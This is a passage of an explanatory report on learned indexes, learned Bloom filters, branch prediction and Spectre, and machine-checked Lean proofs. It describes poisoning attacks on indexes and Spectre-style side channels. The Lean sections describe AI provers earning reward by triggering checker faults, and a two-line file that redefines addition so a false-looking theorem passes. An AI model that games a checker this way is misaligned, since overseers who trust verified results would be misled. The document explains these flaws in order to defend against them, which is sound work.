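ALEX was fastest on average, but it had ten times as many slow insertions as the B+-tree, and most of them came in bursts. ALEX fills every node to 70% when it first loads a dataset, and it rebuilds a node that reaches 80%. If new keys are spread evenly across the nodes, all the nodes reach 80% at about the same time, when the data has grown by a factor of 8/7. Any operation that needs a node during its rebuild has to wait. Rebuilding nodes in background threads, with a small temporary buffer for new keys, cut the slow insertions to 4,029 with almost no change in total time. This requires spare processor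 cores, and it made things worse when keys arrived in sorted order.

The advantage also depends on the data and shrinks as the index grows. On one dataset, with a single thread and mostly lookups, ALEX started at 3.51 million operations per second, against 1.63 million for ART and 1.12 million for the B+-tree. As the table grew from 50 to 200 million keys, ALEX lost a quarter of its speed, while ART became slightly faster. On map data from OpenStreetMap, which straight lines fit badly, ART was faster at all but one table size. With 32 threads and an equal mix of reads and writes, ART was faster from the start.

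Learned indexes handle range queries, such as a request for all orders from one week, less well. Gaps and buffers scatter neighbouring records, so reading them in order takes longer. When Zhang and colleagues tested an equal mix of range queries, insertions and deletions, ALEX roughly matched the B+-tree on Amazon data but was much slower on the map data. Their own index, HIRE, uses models where the keys lie close to a straight line and ordinary B+-tree nodes elsewhere.

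### Attacks on the model

Someone who can add keys to a database can choose keys that make the model's predictions less accurate. Because the search still corrects each guess, the aim is to waste resources, as it is with texts that slow down speculative decoding.

Yang, Kornaropoulos and Cheng (2024), in *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on Dynamic Learned Indexes*, attacked ALEX in three ways. Inserting runs of consecutive keys forced it to retrain its models repeatedly, and throughput fell by a factor of up to 1,641. Inserting keys chosen to make nodes expand raised memory use by up to 31%. The third attack inserted the same key a few hundred times in a database that allowed duplicates. ALEX kept splitting the node to spread out the load, but splitting can't separate identical keys, and each attempt could double the size of a table of pointers until the machine ran out of memory. This is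 worse than a slow lookup, because a database that has run out of memory may not return a result at all. A natural fallback would be to limit splitting and store the duplicates in an ordinary list.

Jue (2026), in *Poisoning Learned Index Structures*, found much smaller effects on ALEX. Bad keys already in the data when ALEX was built slowed lookups by at most 3%. Keys inserted later made lookups up to 2.8 times as slow. But Jue timed only lookups, between batches of insertions, so the figures leave out the time ALEX spent rebuilding itself. Random keys eventually did about as much damage as keys chosen with full knowledge of the index, which suggests ordinary changes in the data could have similar effects.

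The PGM-index resists poisoning better. Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index*, assumed an attacker who knows every key and can add 10% more before the index is built. The attack made the index between 1.46 and 120 times as large on real datasets and slowed lookups by up to 22%. With the same extra keys, a B+-tree grew by 10% and its speed barely changed.

Even after growing by a factor of 120, the index was much smaller than the B+-tree, at 1.2 megabytes compared with 15.6. It had started at only about 0.01 megabytes because the dataset was so regular that 663 segments covered 200 million keys. The loss of speed may matter more. On Amazon data, the attack eliminated the index's speed advantage over the B+-tree by raising its average lookup time from about 0.80 to 0.96 microseconds.

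Lookup times can also be a side channel. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) cites earlier work showing that someone who times queries to a PGM-index may learn how the stored keys are distributed, even without permission to see them.

### Learned Bloom filters

When a program only needs to know whether a key is in a set, it can use a Bloom filter, which takes very little memory. The filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. Fixed scrambling formulas, called hash functions, compute a few positions from each key, and adding the key sets the bits at those positions to 1. To test a key, the program checks the bits at that key's positions and answers yes if they are all 1. The answer is always yes for a stored key and usually no for an absent one. An absent key gets a wrong yes, called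 a false positive, if other keys happen to have set all its bits.

Kraska and colleagues proposed putting a trained classifier in front of a Bloom filter. The program returns yes if the classifier scores a key above a threshold. Otherwise it checks the Bloom filter, which holds every stored key that scored too low. Every stored key therefore gets a yes, however bad the classifier is. The design saves memory if the classifier is small and misses few keys.

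The backup filter checks only the queries the classifier rejects, so nothing in the structure catches a query the classifier wrongly accepts. *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters, and Optimizing by Sandwiching* (Mitzenmacher, 2019) shows that the false positive rate then depends on the queries. In its example, the set contains 500 of the roughly 1,000 numbers between 1,000 and 2,000, plus 500 others scattered below a million. The classifier accepts everything between 1,000 and 2,000, including about 500 numbers that aren't in the set. If queries are spread evenly up to a million, about 0.05% of them hit one of those numbers. If they are spread evenly up to 100,000, about 0.5% do. (The paper gives 0.02% and 0.2%, apparently by mistake, but the rise is tenfold either way.) If all the queries fall between 1,000 and 2,000, every query for a number outside the set gives a false positive.

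An attacker who knows the keys stored in a learned Bloom filter can cause false positives without seeing the classifier. Mitzenmacher (2018) explains in *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters and Related Structures* that queries similar to the stored keys are likely to score highly. Knowing the keys doesn't help against an ordinary Bloom filter unless the attacker also has the filter or its hash functions.

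The effect of a false positive depends on what the system does next. A Bloom filter usually runs before a slower, exact test. If a database checks the filter before reading from disk, a false positive causes one unnecessary read, which finds nothing. A web browser might use a filter to recognise dangerous addresses. If it looks up each flagged address in the full list, a false positive causes a short delay, but if it blocks flagged addresses without that lookup, a false positive stops the user from opening a harmless site.

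## Branch prediction in processors

A processor running a database or any other program guesses the outcomes of hundreds of millions of branches a second. Branches are instructions that send a program one way or another depending on a condition. In the standard test programs simulated for *Dynamic Branch Prediction with Perceptrons* (Jiménez and Lin, 2001), 100 million branches corresponded to roughly half a billion instructions, so about one instruction in five was a branch.

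A fast processor starts later instructions before it has finished earlier ones, but at a branch it may not yet know which instructions come next. If the branch's condition depends on a value in main memory, the value can take several hundred clock cycles to arrive, as Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) explain in *Spectre Attacks*. (A clock cycle is the processor's basic unit of time, usually less than a nanosecond.) The processor predicts the branch's direction and carries on without waiting for the value.

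### From a guess to a committed result

Suppose a shop's program adds a delivery charge to any order under 50 euros, and the order total has not yet arrived from memory when the processor reaches the branch that decides whether to add the charge. Most of the recent orders were larger, so the branch predictor, a circuit that learns from past branches, predicts that this one is too. The processor saves a copy of its registers, which hold the values it is working on, and starts running the instructions for an order without the charge.

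The processor holds the results in a queue called the reorder buffer. An instruction leaves the queue only after every earlier instruction has finished. The processor then commits its result, making it visible to the rest of the system. When the order total arrives, the processor computes the condition and compares it with the guess. If the total is 70, the guess was right, and the results leave the queue in order. If the total is 42, the processor discards everything it did after the branch, restores the saved registers and runs the instructions that add the charge.

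The predictor guesses which way a branch will go, and the circuits that compute the branch condition check the guess. The processor never commits results from beyond a branch until those circuits have determined its actual direction, so it commits exactly the instructions that the program would have executed without guessing. Even if the predictor were always wrong, the program would run more slowly but leave the same values in the registers and in memory.

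The processor checks its guess by computing the branch condition, which takes as long as it would without a guess. Guessing still saves time because the processor does useful work while the check runs. The formula at the start of this report leaves out this overlap because it assumes that the guess, the check and the fallback happen one after another.

### What mispredictions cost

After a misprediction, the processor has to fetch instructions from the other path and start them from the beginning. Behrendt, Pun and Nair (2025), in *Taming Wild Branches*, put the typical cost at 15 to 30 cycles. If 20% of instructions are branches, the predictor gets 3% of them wrong and each miss costs 20 cycles, the average loss is

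0.20 × 0.03 × 20 = 0.12 cycles per instruction.

The same delay slows a faster processor by a larger proportion. A processor that otherwise completes one instruction per cycle would need 1.12 cycles for each, which makes it 11% slower. One that otherwise completes four per cycle would need 0.37 cycles for each instead of 0.25, and would lose about a third of its speed.

*Branch Prediction Is Not A Solved Problem* (Lin and Tarsa, 2019) reports that a simulated processor based on Intel's Skylake design would complete 18.5% more instructions per cycle with perfect branch prediction. The gain would be 55.3% for a version that could handle four times as much work at once.

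### The perceptron predictor

The simplest predictors keep a small counter for each branch. The counter goes up when the program takes the branch and down when it doesn't, and the predictor guesses "taken" when the count is high. More accurate designs also use the outcomes of other recent branches, with a separate counter for each combination. That takes a lot of memory, because 8 recent outcomes have 256 combinations and 28 have about 268 million.

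Jiménez and Lin replaced the counters with perceptrons, which are among the simplest neural networks. A perceptron has one weight for each recent outcome, so 28 outcomes need only 28 weights, plus one for the branch's general tendency. Each outcome x is 1 if the program took that branch and −1 if it didn't. The predictor computes

y = w0 + w1x1 + w2x2 + … + whxh,

where h is the number of outcomes it remembers, and predicts "taken" if y is zero or more.

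Once the processor knows the true direction t, which is 1 or −1, the predictor adjusts its weights if the prediction was wrong or if y was within a threshold of zero. It adds t to w0 and t × x to each of the other weights. A weight therefore increases when its earlier branch went the same way as the current one and decreases otherwise. The best threshold in their tests was 1.93h + 14, rounded down, which is 68 for 28 outcomes.

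The table shows one update with three remembered outcomes. The perceptron computes y = 1 + 3 − 2 + 0 = 2 and predicts "taken", but the program doesn't take the branch, so t = −1.

| | General tendency | Latest branch | One before | Two before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome x | 1 (always) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Old weight | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| New weight | 0 | 2 | −3 | 1 |

If the same three outcomes come up again, y = 0 + 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, and the perceptron predicts "not taken".

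With 4 kilobytes of memory, the perceptron predictor mispredicted 6.89% of branches, about a tenth fewer than gshare, a leading predictor based on counters. At that size, the perceptron worked best using the outcomes of 28 earlier branches, and gshare using 8. A perceptron can only add up evidence from separate outcomes, so it can't learn a branch that the program takes exactly when two earlier branches went different ways, but a table of counters can.

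### TAGE and convolutional helpers

The branch predictor TAGE keeps several tables of counters, each covering a longer history than the one before, for example the last 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 outcomes. A short tag on each entry identifies the branch and history it belongs to. TAGE uses the matching entry with the longest history, or a simple counter for the branch if nothing matches. Most of its memory can then go to short histories, which are useful more often, while a few entries capture patterns that stretch over hundreds of branches. *Investigating reservoir computing for branch prediction in pipelined processors* (2026) still used TAGE as a near state-of-the-art baseline.

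TAGE-SC-L, a version of TAGE, won the 2016 branch prediction championship. It adds a loop predictor, for loops that run a fixed number of times, and a "statistical corrector", similar to a perceptron, that can override TAGE's low-confidence predictions.

Both designs predict poorly when the position of the useful information in the history varies. *Improving Branch Prediction By Modeling Global History with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Tarsa, Lin and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a small program in which an earlier branch always determines the outcome of a later one. A loop between them runs a different number of times each time, so the earlier outcome might be five places back once and twelve the next. TAGE-SC-L predicted the later branch correctly 68% of the time and a perceptron 69%, hardly better than always guessing the more common direction.

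A convolutional network applies the same pattern detector at every position, so it can recognise the earlier branch wherever it appears, and it got every prediction right in this example. Tarsa and colleagues proposed adding such networks as helpers for individual hard-to-predict branches. Engineers would train them in advance on recordings of a program and load them into the processor whenever the program runs.

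Restricting each weight to −1, 0 or 1 makes the helpers practical because it turns most of the arithmetic into simple logic. Each helper then needs between 336 bytes and 5.2 kilobytes. On standard test programs, these reduced versions cut mispredictions on 24% of the hard branches, by an average of 14.4%. Full-precision networks cut mispredictions on 47% of the hard branches, by an average of 36.6%, but would be impractical to build into a processor.

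A predictor has to be fast because the processor has to fetch the next instructions in the next cycle. If the processor had to wait an extra cycle for every prediction, it would lose 0.2 cycles per instruction, more than the 0.12 lost to mispredictions in the example above. Large tables take longer to read, so some processors use two predictors. A small one predicts immediately, and a slower, more accurate one can override it a little later. An override wastes far fewer cycles than a full misprediction.

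### Branches that stay hard to predict

A few branches cause most of the remaining errors. In Lin and Tarsa's tests with an 8-kilobyte TAGE-SC-L, about ten branches in each stretch of 30 million instructions accounted for 55.3% of mispredictions on average. Giving the predictor eight times as much memory raised performance by only 2.7%. The hard branches kept taking up new table entries for histories that rarely came up again, which displaced useful ones. In large programs such as databases, the problem was instead thousands of branches that ran too few times for the predictor to learn them.

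Recent attempts to improve branch predictors have gained little. Behrendt and colleagues added perceptrons to a 159-kilobyte TAGE-SC-L predictor to handle the branches that are hardest to predict. Mispredictions per thousand instructions fell from 3.451 to 3.405, which saves about one cycle per thousand instructions if each misprediction takes 20 cycles. Enlarging TAGE-SC-L to 192 kilobytes, slightly more than the combined design used, achieved half of that improvement.

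Constantinou, Perais and Sazeides (2026), in *The Non-Predictability of Mispredicted Branches using Timing Information*, tried using a new source of evidence, the time a branch takes to resolve, to detect mispredictions. For one branch in a sorting routine, the predictor was right in about 80% of cases still unresolved after 8 cycles, but in only 34% of those still unresolved after 14, so a processor could treat the delay as a warning and switch to the other path early. Across all their tests, though, timing gave no gain over a TAGE predictor with unlimited tables, and it helped with only two hard branches.

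### How Spectre got secrets from discarded work

Before 2018, processor designers assumed that wrong guesses did not affect security, because the processor undid them. In January of that year, Kocher and colleagues and Horn (2018) of Google's Project Zero independently showed that a wrong guess could reveal secrets. Kocher and colleagues named the attack Spectre and demonstrated it on Intel, AMD and Arm-based processors.

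The leak involves the cache, a small memory that keeps copies of recently used data and is much faster to read than main memory. When a processor discards work after a wrong guess, it restores the registers, but the data it loaded during that work stays in the cache.

Suppose the discarded instructions read a secret number and used it to choose which part of a table to load. If the number was 5, part 5 is now in the cache. The processor has erased the 5 from its registers, but part 5 still loads faster than the other parts. A program that can measure the difference in loading time learns the number without permission to read it.

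An attacker can also influence the guesses, because a predictor learns from the programs that run on the processor, and one of them may be the attacker's. By running suitable branches, the attacker can train the predictor to make a particular mistake in somebody else's program. In a demonstration on one Intel processor, Horn read the memory of the operating-system kernel, the most privileged part of the system, at about 2,000 bytes per second. Kocher and colleagues also read data from a browser's memory with JavaScript, the language of ordinary web pages.

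The check and the rollback guarantee that registers and memory end up with the values the program should have produced, and Spectre doesn't break that guarantee. But the guarantee doesn't cover secrecy, which depends on what an observer can learn from timing as well as on what the program computes. Packet sizes can similarly reveal information about a chat even when every word of the answer is right. A rollback also restores only what its designers chose to record, which matters for AI agents whose actions affect the outside world.

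### Defences and their costs

Restoring the cache as well would close only one side channel. Kocher and colleagues point out that discarded work can also reveal information by competing with other work for the processor's arithmetic units.

The most direct defence is to stop the processor from running ahead at dangerous branches. Intel and AMD recommended barrier instructions for this, but *PerSpectron* (2026) notes that these instructions eliminate the speed gained from guessing at those branches. In tests on three cryptographic libraries, one software defence added 21.3% to the running time on average, while the closest alternative added 24.9% and gave weaker protection. Browser makers instead made it harder to measure time precisely and moved websites into separate processes, as *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) describes.

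Other defences let the processor keep guessing but clear or isolate the predictor's memory, so that one program can't train the predictor to make wrong guesses for another. Notes for a set of Linux patches archived by Patchew (2025) describe one such defence, a hardware control on newer Intel processors, as having low overhead.

Researchers have repeatedly found ways around these defenses. In 2025, VUSec's *Training Solo* showed that even perfect isolation between programs isn't enough, because an attacker can get the victim's own branches to train the predictor. That year, researchers at ETH Zurich also found that a customer's virtual machine in the cloud could read data from the computer hosting it. They proposed clearing the predictor whenever control passes from the virtual machine to the host, a fix that TechRadar's *New Spectre-based CPU vulnerability allows guests to steal sensitive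 data* describes as having low overhead.

In *TONTOU* (August 2026), Trujillo and Yan exploited the short gap between clearing the predictor and using it. An ordinary program can set a timer that interrupts the processor, and a well-timed interruption retrains the predictor during the gap. On an AMD processor with all current defences switched on, their attack read the operating-system kernel's memory at 5.47 bytes per second. In five of ten attempts, it found the file that holds the scrambled administrator password. A processor could block interruptions during the gap, but MIT EECS's *New type of attack can slip past the defenses* reports that this would probably slow it down too much.

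AMD released a patch. Trujillo and Yan also caused mispredictions in the operating-system kernel on Intel processors, but their complete attack was on AMD. In *TONTOU* (2026), Intel says it has seen no real-world attack of this kind on its processors and plans no further guidance.

Another attack followed in September. Browsers and some other programs generate machine code as they run, delete it and later put new code in the same place. VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) shows that predictions learned from the deleted code can survive and send the processor to the wrong point in the new code. VUSec built two working attacks on the Linux kernel. Linux had already added a defence in July that clears old predictions before new code reuses the space, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-64508* (2026).

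Spectre also affects newer processor families. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that commercial chips using RISC-V, an open alternative to Intel's and Arm's instruction sets, were vulnerable to all the major Spectre variants. Existing software defences don't transfer directly to these chips.

Some researchers now prove that a defence preserves secrecy. *SpecIBT* (2026) presents a defence with a machine-checked proof that it protects against Spectre. Such a proof still depends on an accurate description of what the processor does and what an attacker can observe. *SpecIBT* lists unclear attacker models and overly optimistic assumptions among the reasons earlier defences failed.

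## Proof search checked by a kernel

Machine-checked proofs, like the one for SpecIBT, use a formal language precise enough for a program to check every step. A proof assistant is software for writing and checking such proofs. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Lean's main library, Mathlib, has more than 700 contributors and contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions that new proofs can use.

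A processor or a database could do its job without guessing, only more slowly, but proof search has no such fallback. When a model fails to find a proof, it has used up its allotted computation and the question is still open.

### What the kernel checks

A Lean theorem consists of a statement and a proof. This one states that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
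```

P and Q stand for any two statements, ∧ means "and", and h names the assumption that both hold. The conclusion, Q ∧ P, comes before :=, and the proof comes after it. Since h proves P and Q together, h.1 proves P and h.2 proves Q. The angle brackets combine the two into a proof of Q ∧ P.

The kernel is the small part of Lean that checks finished proofs. It works out what each piece proves and compares the result with the statement. Here it confirms that h.2 proves Q, h.1 proves P, and the pair proves Q ∧ P. If someone writes ⟨h.1, h.2⟩ instead, Lean reports an error, because the first position needs a proof of Q but h.1 proves P.

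Longer proofs would be tedious to write like this, so people and models mostly write commands called tactics, which Lean runs to build the proof object. Some tactics are large, complicated programs, but a bug in one can't make a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks the finished object however Lean built it. This makes the proof object a certificate, like the odd cycle in the colouring puzzle.

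### The search loop

A model can guess a whole proof at once or one step at a time. To prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n^2 (for example, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9), the model might propose induction, which means proving the claim for n = 0 and then proving that if it holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. Lean accepts this step and replaces the original goal with these two goals.

For n = 0 there is nothing to add, so the sum is 0, which equals 0^2. For the other goal, adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, to n^2 gives (n + 1)^2, which a standard algebra tactic can confirm. If the model proposes a step that doesn't apply, Lean returns an error message and the model tries something else. A proof counts only when no goals are left and the kernel accepts the result.

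Frequent checking makes the search much shorter. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and the model guesses each one correctly half the time. A guess at the whole proof then passes about once in a million (2^20) attempts. If Lean checks each step before the model goes on, the model needs two attempts per step on average, or 40 in all. Real searches are harder, because Lean will also accept a valid step that doesn't help complete the proof.

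### Training on accepted proofs

Developers can also use the kernel's results to train the model through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and training makes the choices that earned a reward more likely. For proofs, the reward can be 1 if Lean accepts the attempt and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to grade the attempts by hand.

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that Hubert, Mehta and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, learned this way. It solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad after people had translated them into Lean, though it took up to three days on some.

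Training also rewards anything that the grading software wrongly accepts. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) discusses a fault exposed by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. An ordinary tactic could cause Lean to drop a theorem without recording it, so the kernel never checked the proof. A model can find such a fault without planning to cheat. It tries millions of proofs, one happens to trigger the fault, and the reward makes similar proofs more common.

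Replaying everything through the kernel would prevent this. In the discussion of Rute's proposal, Chris Bailey pointed out that this stricter check suits high-profile results but is too slow for a training loop.

### How Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem

By 2026 the leading systems could handle proofs far longer than any Olympiad solution. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n if n is 3 or more. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, but nobody had produced a complete version that a computer could check. Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, assigned a team of agents powered by Claude, the company's model, to write one in Lean.

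The agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform built by Peng and others. According to DAPLab (2026), Peng's research group at Columbia University, the platform organises a project as a tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent can prove a theorem assuming that several smaller statements hold, while other agents work on those statements in parallel. Lean checks each link, so a mistake in one branch can't spread to the rest.

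The run started early on 7 August, and the platform marked the theorem as proved on 17 August. Anthropic counts 29,511 theorems, or about 2,700 a day, along with some 533,000 smaller lemmas. The proof has about 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib. For comparison, Hales says the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took 500,000 lines and 20 years of human work.

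Machine-written proofs are often longer than they need to be. The company Math Inc. used AI to formalise a related theorem on packing spheres in 24 dimensions, also in about 500,000 lines, and later pruning reduced the proof to 200,000. The kernel accepts valid proofs of any length, so the AI doesn't have to find a short one.

### Results by late 2026

Fermat's Last Theorem already had a proof, but other systems were settling open questions. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten new results in mathematics and computer science, all with Lean versions. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that people used the model to write up its arguments as papers, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. When the work is done in this order, the kernel checks a proof only after the model has found it, and a paper without a Lean version has passed no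 exact check.

This matters for OpenAI's much larger release of 6 October, which contained 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI listed 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 42% had a complete Lean proof. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

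*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes a warning from OpenAI's notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." One risk is that the manuscripts build on each other. The release includes a 62-page proof that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. When Leech and colleagues wrote, that proof depended on two other new manuscripts that nobody had confirmed.

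The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture does have a Lean version. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than the standard methods give is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast solution. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reported the day after the release that apparently no human had yet understood this proof, or almost any of the others. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for years, found much of the text unclear.

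On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the function's zeros lie on a single line, apart from a regular series that mathematicians already understood. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), the release consisted of a four-page note and the Lean code, without a paper.

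Lean checked all of the code, which is about 17 million lines long. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted the result.

Aaronson (2026) observes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that no AI result with a Lean proof had yet been retracted, though several without one had. The kernel can establish that the hypothesis is true without giving anyone a reason they can follow, and Aaronson expects mathematicians to spend years extracting ideas they can explain to each other.

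### The cost of finding and of checking

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that nanoda, an independently written kernel, checked the whole proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds. Claude's agents took 11 days to write the Fermat proof, which is about three quarters the length of the Riemann Hypothesis proof. Writing it took roughly 570 times as long as nanoda's check, although these are two different proofs and the 11 days don't show how many agents were working at once.

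OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result in the October release took ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chat service, about three hours of thinking on average. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this cost between $100 and $1,000 per result. Finding all ten of the August results cost about $2,000, or $200 each, excluding the cost of writing them up and translating them into Lean.

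Those averages exclude failed attempts. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372, or 9%. If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, the whole effort used 12,000 hours of thinking, or about 32 hours per result.

That search left the other 3,600 or so problems unresolved, but its failure doesn't show that they have no proof, because it stopped early. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) proves that this limit holds for any model. A checker can settle every individual proof in a limited number of steps, so the loop is right whenever it reports success. A better model finds more proofs within its budget, but any loop that eventually gives up will do so on infinitely many statements that have a proof.

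In *The Equational Theories Project*, Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) took 4,694 simple algebraic laws, such as x ∗ y = y ∗ x, and asked which laws imply which others, a total of 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions. People and automatic search programs contributed proofs, and no referee had to read them because Lean checked every one. The contributors finished answering these questions in April 2025. When they considered only finite structures, they could not settle one question and its mirror image. They suspect that the implication is false, but they have no counterexample.

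### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

The kernel can check that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what people intended. This difference is the specification gap in mathematics.

Some mistakes in stating a true theorem in Lean produce a false one. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. Somebody who forgets this might ask for a proof that a − b + b = a for all natural numbers, which is false because 2 − 3 + 3 equals 3 in Lean. No proof exists, so a search for one would run until its time limit.

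Other mistakes make a hard theorem trivial to prove. Suppose a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem accidentally requires n to be both at least 3 and less than 3. No number meets both conditions, so the theorem is vacuously true, and Lean accepts a very short proof of it. A model optimized to produce accepted proofs will do especially well on statements like this.

Such mismatches are common even in small, heavily used collections. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) reports discrepancies between the Lean statement and the original wording in more than half of a standard set of competition problems that researchers use to compare provers.

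In the October release, OpenAI's model wrote both the proofs and many of the formal statements, and four days later nobody had confirmed that those statements matched the original problems. The risk of a mismatch varies from result to result. One of the formalised proofs shows that the zeta function has no zeros in part of the region where, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, every zero lies on a single line. Kang and Kim note that the catalogue listed its review status as unchecked. But the formal statement is only nine lines long and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the zeta function, so Leech and colleagues see little room for error.

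A hostile guesser can create the gap on purpose. Rute gives a two-line example, which looks like this with the names changed:

```
local instance fakeAdd : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
theorem oops : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

The first line redefines the plus sign for natural numbers as multiplication. The second line then states that 1 × 0 = 0, and the tactic `rfl` proves it by computing both sides. The file compiles, and a separate program that replays the proof through the kernel accepts it. If a user asks Lean to print the theorem, it appears as 1 + 0 = 0. The kernel was right to accept the proof, because the statement it checked is true, but the printed version misleads the reader.

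### Comparing statements and listing axioms

The remedy is to have someone trusted write the statement in a short file that contains nothing else and uses only trusted definitions. The guesser submits its proof in a separate file, and a program compares the statement proved there with the trusted one. It compares them in the form that the kernel uses, where every symbol points to its definition. If the plus sign points to addition in the trusted file but to multiplication in the submitted one, the program rejects the proof.

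The comparison doesn't cover what the proof assumes. Lean lets users add axioms, which it accepts without proof, so a guesser could add the theorem it needs as an axiom. Lean also has a placeholder called `sorry` for unfinished parts of a proof. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (Koomullil, 2026) explains that the kernel alone would accept a proof consisting only of `sorry`, because Lean treats it as an axiom that proves anything. A second program therefore lists every axiom the proof depends on and allows only three standard ones, including the axiom of choice.

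The table shows which check catches which problem, assuming that the kernel itself has no flaw.

| Problem | Kernel | List of axioms | Comparison with trusted statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A step doesn't follow | Rejects | – | – |
| The proof uses `sorry` or an invented axiom | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| The file redefines addition | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| The trusted statement is itself wrong | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

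The programs that run these checks also need protection from the guesser. Niels Voss pointed out in the same discussion that a Lean file can run arbitrary code when opened, so a malicious file could alter the copy of Lean meant to check it. It is safest to build the proof on one machine, then export the proof object and check it on another that runs none of the guesser's code.

The checks on the Riemann hypothesis followed this pattern. The communities wrote a separate file with Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Sutherland found that the main theorems used only the three standard axioms.

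### What people still have to read

A wrong statement in the trusted file passes every automatic check, so people have to read that file, which is usually short. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counts twelve formal statements to read for OpenAI's August results, compared with 249 pages of papers. The reader also has to check every definition that a statement uses. Mistakes in Mathlib's definitions tend to surface because many people have read them and thousands of other theorems depend on them, but a definition that a model wrote for a single proof hasn't been tested in this way.

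The Riemann hypothesis release contains both sorts of statement. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the twenty or so lines that state the release's theorems. The line about the zeta function comes from Mathlib, where experts had already studied it closely. Three others extend the result to related functions called Dirichlet L-functions, and their wording is original to the release.

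Two of those three are claims that every zero with a real part strictly greater than 0 has a real part of exactly 1/2. The inequality must be strict because some of these functions also have zeros with a real part of exactly 0. If the condition were "at least 0", the statements would be false and no sound checker would accept a proof. A mistaken condition of "greater than 1" would be harder to notice, because the statements would be true. They would also be almost worthless, since mathematicians have known for more than a century that these functions have no zeros there. A proof would pass the kernel and the list of axioms, and it would also pass the comparison if the trusted file contained the same mistake.

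## The flaws AI found in proof checkers in 2026

The checks on Lean proofs described so far assume that the kernel works. In 2026 people using AI found a series of soundness bugs, flaws that let a checker accept an invalid proof. People usually demonstrate such a bug by proving False, a statement that by definition has no proof. Anything follows from False, so a kernel that accepts a proof of it can be made to accept a proof of any statement.

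### From January to September

The people who first built and used proof assistants wanted their proofs to be right. In an older mailing-list thread with Makarius, Tjark Weber noted that users of Isabelle and similar systems typically act in good faith. Henrik Böving made the same point about Lean in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, a discussion started by Hanson (2026). Böving wrote that Lean, in everyday use, assumes its user is "kind and well intended" and takes shortcuts to run faster.

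Hanson had just shown that a malicious user could fake a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with a short file that put a malformed number into Lean's memory. The file passed SafeVerify, a program for checking untrusted proofs, but failed in Comparator, which compares a submitted theorem with a trusted statement. Comparator first writes the proof out as text and reads it back, which turned the malformed number into an ordinary one, so the proof no longer worked.

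In March a researcher using Claude reportedly found seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq, another widely used proof assistant, formerly called Coq.

Lean 4.32.1, released on 22 July, fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes (2026), an attacker could exploit the bug only by running malicious code in the same process as the kernel, and such code already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. Comparator was not vulnerable to the bug.

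Three days later Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, produced with AI assistance, containing a purported disproof of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has found an exception, yet Lean accepted the disproof, and so did Nanoda, the independently written kernel that later checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

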